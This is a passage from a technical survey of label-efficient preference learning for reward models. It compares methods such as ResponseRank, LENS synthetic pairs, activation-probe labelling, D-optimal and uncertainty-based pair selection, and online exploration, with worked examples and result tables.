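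|---|---|---|
| None (pairwise baseline) | 52.6% | 78.4% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| Random order | 47.7% | 76.3% |
| Response time | 47.2% | 74.0% |

Response time, which gave the method its name, worked no better than a random order. MultiPref's annotators also rated several qualities and wrote justifications, so the recorded time covers much more than the decision. The median within-annotator correlation between response time and agreement was only −0.08. Using the annotators' stated preference strength raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. There were fewer clear preferences than slight ones, so a third of the comparisons could not be matched with one of a different strength and were used as ordinary pairs in training.

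Agreement between annotators worked best as a measure of preference strength. A clear preference counts as 1, a slight one as 0.5 and a tie as 0, with positive scores for one response and negative scores for the other. The strength is the absolute value of the average. If two people clearly prefer a response, one slightly prefers it and one declares a tie, the strength is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625. With this signal, ResponseRank matched the baseline's RewardBench 2 score using about 30% fewer pairs.

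But each of those pairs needs four judgements, so matching the baseline with 70% of the pairs takes 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 times as many preference labels. The baseline scores 52.6% on RewardBench 2 when every training pair is labelled once. With the same number of labels, ResponseRank could use only a quarter of the pairs and would score about 39%, interpolating between its results at 20% and 30% of the data.

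The comparison is much closer on MultiPref's own test set. ResponseRank scored 74.5% with a fifth of the pairs, while the baseline scored 74.2% with all of them when trained for two epochs instead of three. The test labels are majority votes from the same kind of annotators, which probably favors a signal based on agreement. For a reward model that has to handle unfamiliar prompts, the money seems much better spent on judging new pairs than on judging old ones again.

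Many teams already collect several judgements per pair to check quality, so they can measure agreement without extra annotation. For them, the relevant comparison is between ResponseRank and a pairwise loss that also uses all four judgements, with the degree of agreement as its target probability. Using these targets raised the baseline's RewardBench 2 score by only 0.5 points, leaving ResponseRank about 2.5 points ahead.

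Wrong preference strengths do more harm than missing ones. As Kaufmann and colleagues removed more of the strength information, the RewardBench 2 score gradually fell, reaching the baseline's level with about 75% missing. When they shuffled half of the strengths among the comparisons, the score fell below the baseline. Limiting the rankings to two comparisons made the method much more robust to bad strength signals, but lowered its score when the signal was good. A team that doesn't know how good its signal is should probably start with short rankings.

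### Control tasks

The experiments on control tasks tested whether more accurate reward gaps lead to better policies. A simulator supplied both the preferences and their strengths for 4,000 training pairs in each of four environments. Three involved simulated bodies that walk or swim, and the fourth involved a car merging onto a highway. The strengths given to ResponseRank were the true differences in reward, a cleaner signal than any human annotator could give.

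Even so, reward-model accuracy hardly changed. Without added noise, the largest gain was in the swimming task, from 94.8% to 97.9%, and most of the other differences were within the confidence intervals. The policies' rewards varied more. In the swimming task, the average final reward rose from 21 to 168, but with a standard deviation of 145 over five runs. Policies for the merging task did slightly better at every noise level. In the two-legged walking task, ResponseRank's policies did worse in three of four noise settings, with a final reward of 1,637 against 2,392 at the highest noise. Kaufmann and colleagues call these results a first indication, and five runs per setting can't support a much stronger claim.

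### LENS: new pairs without new text

Making more pairs from a small dataset can also help. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) generate these pairs in a language model's embedding space rather than by editing text. Their method, LENS, first runs each prompt and response through a frozen language model and keeps the final internal representation, called an embedding. For Llama-3.1-8B, this is a list of 4,096 numbers.

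The generator is a variational autoencoder, a pair of small networks. The encoder compresses an embedding into a bell-shaped distribution over 16 numbers, and the decoder turns a point from that distribution back into an embedding. The training loss favors accurate reconstruction and distributions close to a standard normal. An extra term uses the preference labels to push the distributions for preferred and rejected responses apart.

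LENS makes synthetic responses by adding a little random noise to the 16 numbers that represent a real one. It repeats this several times, keeps the candidates that are most likely under the encoder's distribution, and decodes them into embeddings. Each synthetic embedding gets the same label as the original response. LENS then pairs preferred embeddings, real and synthetic, with rejected ones, and trains a small network on the enlarged set with the ordinary pairwise loss. The synthetic embeddings have no corresponding text, so nobody can check their labels by reading them.

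The labels should usually stay correct if the true reward changes smoothly. Suppose the noise and the reconstruction error together can change a response's reward by at most 0.2. A pair with a reward gap of 1.0 then keeps a gap of at least 0.6, but a pair with a gap of 0.3 could be reversed. Tao and colleagues prove a general version of this bound. When they checked the synthetic pairs with a reward model trained on 100,000 pairs, 93.9% kept the original order, and the average gap shrank only from 2.86 to 2.64.

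### A guarantee that points the other way

Tao and colleagues also offer a guarantee that synthetic pairs reduce the reward model's error. Their bound has two parts when there are N real pairs and kN pairs in total. The first is the usual sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√(kN). The second is a bias that arises because the generator doesn't reproduce real embeddings exactly. It shrinks as N^(−p), and the team measured p at about 0.26.

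Dividing this bound by the one for the real pairs alone gives

ratio = 1/√k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρ · N^(1/2 − p)

where ρ compares the sizes of the two kinds of error. Adding synthetic pairs improves the bound only if ρ · N^(1/2 − p) is below 1. Since p is less than 1/2, this quantity grows with N, so the condition sets a maximum number of real pairs. The proof reverses the inequality at this step and concludes that the method needs at least 66 real pairs. With the measured constants, the correct condition is fewer than about 66.

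The mistake matters because all the reported experiments use 100 or more. At N = 1,000 and k = 8, the bound with synthetic pairs is about twice the bound without them. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a benefit from LENS, and the support for it comes from the experiments. The larger bound doesn't show that LENS hurts the reward model, because an upper bound can be loose.

The corrected version is also more intuitive. Sampling error falls faster than the generator's bias, so synthetic pairs should help most when real ones are scarce.

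### What the synthetic pairs are worth

The main experiments started with 1,000 real pairs from either HH-RLHF or TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. The reward model picked the best of 16 responses to each test prompt, and Skywork's 2024 reward model scored that response. The table shows the average scores. Every row but the first used eight times the original number of pairs.

| Training data | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
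|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real pairs only | 1.43 | 0.78 |
| With LENS pairs | 2.20 | 1.48 |
| With generated text, small network | 1.73 | 1.11 |
| With generated text, whole model fine-tuned | 1.93 | 1.23 |
| With noise added directly to embeddings | 1.46 | 0.79 |

LENS beat generated text on both datasets, even though the text method used more human labels. The reward model that chose the best and worst generated responses was trained on the full datasets, with more than 100,000 pairs each, while LENS used only the 1,000 seed pairs. LENS made its pairs in 0.2 hours instead of 3.6, using a generator with half a million parameters instead of a language model with eight billion. It needs less computation than generating text, but training on the real pairs alone would need no generator.

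With 100 real pairs, using LENS to quadruple the dataset raised the HH-RLHF score from 0.68 to 0.93, still far below the 1.43 from 1,000 real pairs without LENS. If the score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of pairs, 0.93 corresponds to a little over 200 real pairs, for a break-even ratio of just under a half. This estimate is crude because it relies on two points on the baseline's curve. The benefit persisted up to 50,000 real pairs, further than the theory would suggest.

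LENS computes every synthetic pair from the real pairs and random noise, so it adds no new human information. It does add the assumptions that responses with similar embeddings should get similar rewards and that 16 numbers capture most of the variation that matters. This works like regularisation, a constraint that stops a model from fitting chance patterns in a small dataset. Noise alone didn't have this effect, as the last row shows. The compression may account for much of the benefit. Training a reward model directly on the 16 numbers would test this, but Tao and colleagues don't report that comparison.

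Adding too little or too much noise lowered the score. On HH-RLHF with four times the data, a noise variance of 0.01 gave a score of 1.96, compared with 1.63 for a variance of 0.001 and 1.51 for a variance of 1. Pushing the preferred and rejected distributions too far apart also lowered the score, probably because the synthetic pairs became too easy for the reward model to learn anything from them.

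Wrong seed labels are a bigger worry. In a dataset eight times the original size, one mistaken label becomes about eight mistaken pairs, which all push the reward model toward the same error. The generator also learns to separate the two responses the wrong way round. Tao and colleagues don't test LENS with deliberately flipped labels.

### From 500 labels to 50,000

Generating responses usually costs less than labelling them, so a team may have many real pairs without labels. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, train a small model, a linear probe, on 500 labelled pairs to tell preferred responses from rejected ones, then use it to label up to 50,000 more pairs. The probe's inputs are a language model's activations (its internal numbers) at the last token of each response, taken from layers just past the middle.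 For each unlabelled pair, they score both responses with the probe and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred.

The probe is in effect a tiny reward model, but the study uses its labels to train policies directly, mainly with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO raises the policy's probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones and needs no separate reward model.

On HH-RLHF, the probe agreed with 58% to 62% of the human labels, close to the rate of about 63% at which human annotators agree with each other on this dataset. The same language models' written judgments agreed with only 47% to 51% of the labels, no better than guessing. The activations therefore contained information about these preferences that the written judgments did not. On another dataset, Nectar, the largest model's written judgments were right 90% of the time, so a probe isn't always necessary.

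To find the break-even point, Galatolo and Beloucif kept the probe at 500 labels and trained other policies on increasing numbers of original labels. A language model judged the results. Each cell shows the percentage of comparisons that the policy trained on probe labels won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Policy | 500 original labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 47–29 | 47–41 | 35–56 | 36–57 |
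| Gemma 3 4B | 38–38 | 33–39 | 30–56 | 26–66 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41–30 | 40–34 | 33–51 | 27–62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34–30 | 36–30 | 30–43 | 27–59 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 28–30 | 29–27 | 15–47 | 13–60 |

For four of the five policies, 500 labels and a probe were worth between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels, a break-even ratio of 0.2 to 0.5. For Gemma, they were worth fewer than 1,000. The earlier formula for noisy labels gives a similar answer. If the probe is right 58% to 62% of the time, each of its labels is worth (1 − 2ε)² = 0.03 to 0.06 of an original one, so 50,000 of them are worth roughly 1,300 to 2,900. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the formula assumes random errors and a probe's errors are systematic.

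The study also reports a much larger saving, in which probe labels compete with 50,000 original ones. That result depends heavily on IPO, a variant of DPO meant to reduce overfitting. IPO policies trained on probe labels often beat those trained on all the original labels, but they lost to IPO policies trained on random labels in 12 of 15 combinations of policy and dataset, so something other than label quality is deciding the results, perhaps the training settings. In one case, people in a small evaluation preferred the probe version to the random one by 53% to 26%, although the automatic judge had favoured the random one. With DPO, as one would expect, probe labels usually beat random ones and clearly lost to the 50,000 original ones.

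The new information comes from the unlabelled pairs, which expose the policy to many more prompts and responses, and from whatever the language model learned about quality in pretraining. Only the 500 labels provide information about what this group of people prefers. If they come from an unrepresentative part of the group, the probe repeats their bias across 50,000 pairs, a risk that Galatolo and Beloucif acknowledge. On HH-RLHF, the probe made mistakes most often when the two responses were about equally long, which suggests that it relies partly on length.

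Ordinary labelling noise is easier to handle. Label smoothing, which trains the policy to be less certain of each label, cut the smallest policy's loss rate against 50,000 original labels from 63% to 33%. Most of the avoided losses became ties rather than wins.

### Steering a judge with 130 examples

*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) changes a judge model's activations instead of training a probe, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It shows the model up to 130 labelled examples and averages the outputs of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A search picks the heads that help most. When the model judges a new response, the method replaces those heads' outputs with the stored averages. The reward is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether the response meets the criterion.

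This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's RewardBench score from 72.0% to 77.2%. Putting eight examples in the prompt instead raised it to 74.6%. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, a weaker judge, the method raised the score from 57.9% to 68.8%, while the eight examples lowered it to 50.7%. Both models could already judge responses to some extent, so the examples mainly had to bring out that ability. The method was compared only with other ways of using an untrained judge, not with a pairwise reward model trained on the same 130 examples, so these results don't show how many labels steering would save.

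## Choosing which comparisons to label

The methods in the last section start from pairs that are already labelled. Active selection chooses which pairs to label, spending the labelling budget on those that should improve the reward model most. A team generates candidate responses, estimates how much a label on each possible pair would help, has the most promising pairs labelled, refits the reward model and repeats the process. The candidates usually come from fixed models, but the same loop can run while a policy is learning.

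### The D-optimal rule

The estimate has to come before the label. For the simplified reward model r = θ · φ(x, y), this is possible. Let z be the difference between the two responses' features, and p the probability that the model gives to the first one winning. The pairwise loss for this pair has the second derivative p(1 − p) zzᵀ, whichever response the annotator picks. It measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and a sharper curve leaves less room for error in θ. Adding it up over all the labelled pairs gives the information matrix

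I = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) · z_i z_iᵀ

With enough labels, the inverse of I approximates the covariance of the error in θ. The values of θ that remain plausible then form an ellipsoid with a volume proportional to 1/√det(I). D-optimal selection picks the pairs that make this determinant as large as possible. One new pair changes it to

det(I + w · zzᵀ) = det(I) · (1 + w · zᵀI⁻¹z)

where w = p(1 − p) is the label weight and zᵀI⁻¹z is the model's uncertainty about the reward gap between the two responses. A pair therefore ranks high if the gap is uncertain and either response could win.

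Suppose θ has two components and the labels so far give I = diag(10, 1), which has determinant 10. The data then contain ten times as much information about the first direction as about the second. If the model gives each response in a pair a 0.5 probability of being preferred, w is 0.25. Labeling such a pair raises the determinant to 10.25 if the responses differ by 1 along the first direction, and to 10 × 1.25 = 12.5 if they differ by 1 along the second. The second pair adds ten times as much to the determinant as the first, although both outcomes are equally uncertain under the model.

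A near-tie is most useful to label when the responses differ in large ways that cancel out, such as a dry accurate answer and a lively one with a mistake. The weight w is highest for an even split, at 0.25, and falls to 0.09 when the model is 90% sure and 0.01 when it is 99% sure. But two responses often get similar scores because they are nearly the same, and then z is small. If responses differ along only one direction, the information in a label is proportional to w times the square of the reward gap. It is zero for an exact tie, peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the model gives the better response a 92% chance of being preferred, and then falls again.

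### D-optimal selection with simulated annotators

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) applied the rule to the last layer of a small reward network that takes frozen language-model embeddings as input. The prompts came from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets, the responses came from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, and open reward models served as simulated annotators. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, considered 20,000 candidate pairs and labelled between 125 and 1,000 of them.

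They then checked how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how highly the simulated annotator scored the model's top pick. On both measures, D-optimal selection had better learning curves than rules that chose near-ties, the largest predicted gaps or the most varied pairs. Its curves also varied less between runs. The paper plots these results but doesn't calculate how many labels D-optimal selection would save.

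Smaller batches worked better. Finding the best 125 of 20,000 pairs exactly is intractable, so Shen and colleagues score each pair by how strongly it affects the determinant for the whole pool and select the highest-scoring pairs. This shortcut can pick two near-duplicates in the same batch, which may be one reason frequent refitting helps. Refitting the small network takes only minutes.

In most cases, labelling also became more efficient when responses to different prompts could be compared. With 500 prompts and ten responses to each, there are 22,500 pairs within prompts, and about 12.5 million if responses to different prompts can also be paired (the paper counts each pair twice and reports 25 million). The rule that chooses near-ties improved most, probably because near-ties within a prompt are often near-duplicates, while those across prompts differ in many features.

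It is much less clear that people could supply these labels, because someone would have to judge whether a recipe answers one request better than a poem answers another. A simulated annotator only has to subtract two scores, but it is usually trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt. In that case, its cross-prompt labels partly reflect the arbitrary constants c(x).

The D-optimal rule also extends to rankings, but there can be too many candidate sets to examine them all. For example, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten answers out of 100. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) therefore examine a random sample of at most 100,000 sets at each step of the optimisation. With existing rankings of search results as feedback, the sets they chose always led to a better final ranking than sets drawn uniformly. On Nectar, a dataset of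 questions with seven answers each, they report needing roughly a tenth as many rankings, but that feedback was simulated from a model that fitted the Plackett–Luce assumptions exactly.

### ActiveUltraFeedback

The largest of these experiments led to a different conclusion about which pairs to choose. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 open-weight models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answer each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For every prompt, a selection rule picks two of the 30 responses to compare, so the prompts themselves are not selected.

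The method estimates uncertainty with 20 small networks on top of a frozen 4B Skywork-Reward-V2 model. The average of their outputs is the predicted reward, and the spread measures the uncertainty. After every 64 prompts, the method retrains the small networks on the labels collected so far.

The selection rules use these estimates differently. Suppose four responses have predicted rewards of 2.0 ± 0.3 (A), 1.8 ± 0.2 (B), −1.0 ± 0.8 (C) and −0.6 ± 0.8 (D).

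- InfoMax picks the pair with the least certain outcome. Here that is C and D, because D's chance of winning could be anywhere from 23% to 88%.
- Double Thompson Sampling (DTS) draws a plausible score for each response and takes the highest, then draws again for a second response. It picks A and B.
- MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of winning, then its most dangerous rival. These are also A and B.
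- DeltaUCB picks the pair that could have the largest gap. The top of A's range is 2.3 and the bottom of C's is −1.8, so it picks A and C.
- Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS) takes the highest response from one random draw and the lowest from another, so it pairs A or B with C or D.

Melikidze and colleagues, who designed the last two rules, compared all five with random pairs and three fixed recipes. UltraFeedback's recipe scores four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others. MaxMin scores all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst. DeltaQwen uses no judge and always labels Qwen3-32B's response as better than Qwen3-0.6B's.

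The annotator was another language model, Qwen3-235B, which rated each response from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. The team averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely one. This eliminated ties. On AlpacaEval, the annotator agreed with people 62.7% of the time.

The team used each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model with the pairwise loss. Both started from the same 8B Llama model. The policy column shows the average gain across four benchmarks, in percentage points, from a starting score of 50.6. The reward-model column shows the gain on RewardBench 2, from a starting score of 29.0.

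| Selection rule | Responses judged per prompt | Mean rating, chosen and rejected | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.5 and 3.6 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| UltraFeedback recipe | 4 | 4.7 and 3.8 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 4.9 and 1.6 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 4.5 and 2.9 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 3.7 and 3.2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | 2 | 4.9 and 4.6 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
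| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 4.9 and 4.7 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 4.8 and 2.0 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 4.7 and 2.1 | 12.0 | 33.9 |

### The one-sixth saving applies to policies

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat both those trained on 60,000 random pairs and those trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset, so the break-even ratio is at most one-sixth. Much of the average gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, which uses a language model as the judge, but without it DRTS still gains 8.3 points, compared with 3.6 for random pairs. The advantage also depends on the training algorithm. With the DPO variants IPO and SimPO, random pairs did much better once there were enough of them, although DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached that performance with fewer pairs.

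For reward models, the saving is smaller and may not exist. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs, or about two-thirds of the full original dataset, to match the results of training on all of it. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain was only 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB. Training on random pairs gave a gain of 27.8 in a single run, and the original UltraFeedback pairs averaged 29.8 over five seeds. The policy results held up better, with gains of 11.4 points for DRTS and 10.1 for DeltaUCB.

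Unequal tuning may explain part of the drop. The team tried up to 12 settings for each uncertainty-based rule and chose the best by its benchmark score, while random selection has no settings to tune. The standard deviation between seeds for DRTS was 2.5 points, so the best of 12 equally good runs would beat the average by about four points through luck alone, enough to explain the whole difference between DRTS's two results. DeltaUCB's scores varied less and fell further, so luck explains less of its drop.

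On the prompts from Skywork's curated 2024 data, the original pairs raised the reward model's score by 37.7 points, compared with 26.2 for DeltaUCB's pairs and 22.3 for random pairs. Policies, however, gained more from DeltaUCB's pairs (9.5 points) than from the original pairs (4.4 points).

DeltaQwen is the hardest result to reconcile with the claim that active selection saves labels, because it gave the best policies without using any labels. When two responses differ greatly in quality, the label is easy to guess. If the model gives one response a 95% chance of being preferred, a label adds at most 0.29 bits, compared with one bit for an even split. The policies seem to benefit mainly from training on pairs of good and bad responses, and much less from labels that identify the better one. DeltaQwen's reward model was by far the worst, perhaps because it could learn to recognise the two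 Qwen models' styles.

The selection rules also relied on labels that the totals don't include. Skywork-Reward-V2 had already been trained on 26 million curated pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how well selection works when a team starts with almost no labels and a poor reward model.

### Paying for responses nobody labels

The method generates 30 responses to each prompt and leaves 28 of them out of the final dataset. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that generating all the responses took 600 GPU-hours, judging them took another 600 and the selection loop took 32. They judged every response in advance to make the experiments easier, but a team using the method wouldn't need to.

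Generating extra responses saves money when humans label the comparisons. Generating 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts would take about 100 GPU-hours, or $200 at $2 an hour, while avoiding 50,000 human labels would save at least $5,000 at the prices Skywork's team estimated. With a machine judge, the advantage mostly disappears. Generating and judging two random responses to each of the 60,000 prompts would take about 80 GPU-hours, while selecting pairs for 5,000 to 10,000 prompts would take 56 to 112 GPU-hours.

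A smaller pool can reduce this cost. DRTS remained competitive when the pool contained only the five largest and five smallest models. It did much worse when the pool contained only the 15 largest, presumably because their responses were too similar in quality.

### Near-ties or large gaps

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for nearly the opposite choice. Their goal is to order every pair in a fixed pool correctly. Once it is clear which response in a pair is better, the size of the gap doesn't matter, so further labels on that pair are wasted. They are more useful on close pairs, whose order is still uncertain.

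Their rule doesn't simply pick the closest pair, however. It picks the pair with the largest value of

remaining uncertainty = D(z) − |θ̂ · z|

where θ̂ · z is the predicted gap and D(z) is the margin of error around it. Suppose three pairs have predicted gaps of 3 ± 2, 0.2 ± 0.8 and 0.1 ± 0.3. A rule that looks only at uncertainty would label the first pair, although its order is already clear. A rule that looks only for near-ties would label the third. Zhao and Jun's rule labels the second, which has a remaining uncertainty of 0.6, compared with 0.2 for the third and −1 for the first.

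Their rule can need far fewer labels if only a few pairs are close. In an example with d pairs that have nothing in common, where one pair has a gap of ε and the others have gaps of 1, selecting by uncertainty alone takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

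Zhao and Jun also tested the rule on human labels from HH-RLHF, training a linear layer on frozen Gemma 2 embeddings. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule produced more accurate reward models than five alternatives, including random selection. D-optimal selection did well early on and then levelled off, while choosing the closest pairs started slowly and caught up. In best-of-8 selection, the new rule did better than every alternative according to two reward models used as judges, though some of the differences were within the margin of error.

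Relying on closeness alone is risky. In one simulation, 60 pairs had large gaps in varied directions, and 40 close pairs shared almost the same direction. The near-tie rule used most of its labels on the close pairs, which gave little information about the other directions, and it did significantly worse than all the other methods.

Much of the disagreement comes from whether the goal is to train a reward model or a policy. A reward model that has to order every pair must learn about the close ones, but putting two nearly equal responses in the wrong order does very little harm to a policy. DPO needs examples of what to do more and less often, and two excellent responses provide a weak contrast. This fits the experiment with 30 models, where the uncertainty rule InfoMax was useless for policies but did about as well as any other rule for reward models.

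Labels are also noisier when two responses are close in quality. If the true reward gap is 0.2, people prefer the better response only 55% of the time, and it takes about 400 labels to establish the order at two standard errors. For a gap of 2, it takes three. In Zhao and Jun's theory, close pairs are still worth labeling because the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and labels on other pairs help determine the order of the close ones. A machine judge's errors are more systematic. MaxMinLCB's chosen and rejected responses differed by an average of 0.18 points on a five-point scale, and with a gap that small, the judge's biases may determine many of the labels.

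The two studies also chose from different pools. Zhao and Jun chose among existing pairs, while Melikidze and colleagues could pair a 671B model's answer with a 0.5B model's. DTS and MaxMinLCB produced near-ties only among the best responses, so their poor results don't show that near-ties between middling responses would be equally unhelpful to a reward model.

### Tournament pairings

Swiss tournaments also favour close matches, pairing players with similar scores in every round. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated this method with 100 items that had hidden quality scores. They measured success by the correlation between estimated and true scores. Their best version, Swiss InfoGain, favours matches with a high p(1 − p), the label weight from the D-optimal rule.

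Swiss InfoGain needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 to outperform it, a break-even ratio of about 0.14. The saving isn't necessarily due to the choice of pairs, because the two methods also estimated the scores differently, and none of the eight reported methods fitted a Bradley–Terry model to tournament pairs.

The simulation also does not test a reward model's main task, scoring responses it has never seen. Each of the 100 items had its own score, with no features connecting it to the others, and the items form only 4,950 distinct pairs. The simulation involved no people or neural reward models. In practice, a tournament also needs several rounds of labelling because each round's pairs depend on earlier results, while a team can send out random pairs all at once.

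### Tracking uncertainty in a subspace

Most of these rules need to know how uncertain the reward model is, which is hard to calculate for a whole neural network. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the network's parameters to

θ = θ₀ + A · u

where u has only 200 components. A short training run on a few labelled pairs supplies the starting point θ₀ and the main directions of change, A. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements, then maintains a bell-shaped distribution over u. It updates this distribution after each label without revisiting earlier ones.

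PreferenceEKF samples 100 reward models from the distribution and picks the comparison with the highest information gain. Information gain is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If every model predicts an even split, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If half of them give the first response a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The rule therefore separates real ties from comparisons whose outcome the reward model hasn't yet learned to predict.

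On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 queries each, PreferenceEKF predicted synthetic preferences as well as or better than four other ways of tracking uncertainty. It also trained about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. The version that chose its queries at random also did well, so part of the advantage comes from how the method learns rather than from which queries it selects. Policies trained with the different reward models performed about equally well.

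The results were worse with labels from crowd-sourced human annotators, and none of the methods predicted those preferences well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to annotators wanting different things. A single bell-shaped distribution can describe uncertainty about one person's reward function, but it can't represent two groups with opposite preferences. Active selection could make this worse by repeatedly choosing comparisons on which people disagree, because the labels on those comparisons keep contradicting each other. The main experiments used networks with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models the size of a language model.

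### Selected labels are a biased sample

Actively selected pairs are not a representative sample of the pairs a reward model will score in use. If some set of scores fits people's preferences, this mainly affects how fast the model learns. Pukdee and colleagues showed that if no set of scores fits, the fitted model depends on which pairs are in the data. A rule that favours near-ties can therefore lead to a different reward model from one that favours large gaps, however many pairs are labelled.

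Using earlier labels to choose pairs also invalidates some statistical guarantees. The confidence bound behind Zhao and Jun's theory assumes that earlier labels did not influence which pairs were chosen. To satisfy this assumption, their theoretical algorithm ends by collecting a fresh label for every comparison from its main rounds, which roughly doubles the number of labels. Their practical rule skips this step, so it loses the guarantee.

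Blind spots in the features are harder to detect. If the features don't show whether a citation is real, D-optimal selection will skip pairs that differ only in that respect, while random selection would include some of them by chance. Using part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen pairs would reveal these blind spots and provide an unbiased test set. It would also give the team a learning curve for random selection on its own data.

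## Collecting labels while the policy learns: efficient exploration

Active selection can also run while the policy is still learning. The candidates are then the policy's own responses, which change as it improves. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) built such a loop at Google DeepMind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. It used fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match ordinary training on 200,000, although all the labels came from a simulated annotator.

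### One batch of labels

The policy starts as a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on demonstrations. Training then repeats these steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt.
2. A hundred small reward heads each predict which response would win in all 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm picks the pair on which their predictions vary most.
3. The annotator chooses between those two responses, which gives one label per prompt.
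4. The reward model learns from the 64 new labels with the pairwise loss.
5. The policy learns from the updated reward model.

In the last step, the policy trains on the labelled pair, the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest, and 64 more prompts that the annotator never sees. Each label therefore affects training on many responses through the reward model. When Asghari and colleagues trained the policy directly on the labels, without a reward model, it did only somewhat better than offline training.

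### Disagreement between reward heads

Like PreferenceEKF's information gain, the variance across heads separates real ties from pairs that the reward model hasn't yet learned to predict. Here are the probabilities that three invented heads give to the first response in each of four pairs:

| Pair | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
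| B | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.107 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.062 |
| D | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.0001 |

A rule that favors predictions near one half ranks A and B equally, and both above C. The variance rule ranks B first, then C. All three heads already predict that either label is equally likely for A, while a label on B would be strong evidence against either head 1 or head 3.

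For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." The heads had not yet been trained, so their disagreement could only reflect how differently the language model represents the two answers, and at the start the rule mostly favors pairs whose answers the model represents differently.

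The heads' predictions should also agree on familiar pairs and differ on unfamiliar ones, so each head adds the outputs of two networks. The prior network has random weights that never change, and the differential network learns from the labels. Suppose the labels imply that one response is better by 1.0. If one head's prior network outputs a gap of 2.0, its differential network learns −1.0. If another head's prior network outputs −0.5, its differential network learns +1.5, and both heads now predict 1.0. On a pair unlike any in the data, the differential networks haven't learned to cancel the random priors, so the heads' predictions still differ. Together, these networks add less than 5% to the model's parameters. A separate head supplies the scores that train the policy.

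Reward heads can assign different rewards while predicting the same preferences, because the pairwise loss ignores any constant added to all of a head's scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes this problem, and measuring disagreement about preferences rather than rewards avoids it. For example, three heads that score two responses 6 and 5, 1 and 0, and −4 and −5 all predict that the first wins 73% of the time, yet their rewards for each response differ by up to 10. The selection rules that Melikidze and colleagues tested use the spread of the rewards, so they depend on training that limits these constants.

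No formula guarantees that the heads' disagreement matches the reward model's epistemic uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that the pairwise loss makes this harder, because a 51% preference and a 99% preference can produce the same label. The heads also share one language model, so they can all be wrong together if its features miss something.

### A small push that prevents collapse

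For a response Y paired with Y′, the policy's training signal is

signal for Y = P(Y beats Y′) − 1/2 + ε

where P comes from the reward model and ε is a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. If P is 0.6 and there is no nudge, the signals are +0.10 for Y and −0.10 for Y′. With an ε of 0.02, they become +0.12 and −0.08. If the responses are equally good, both get +0.02 instead of zero.

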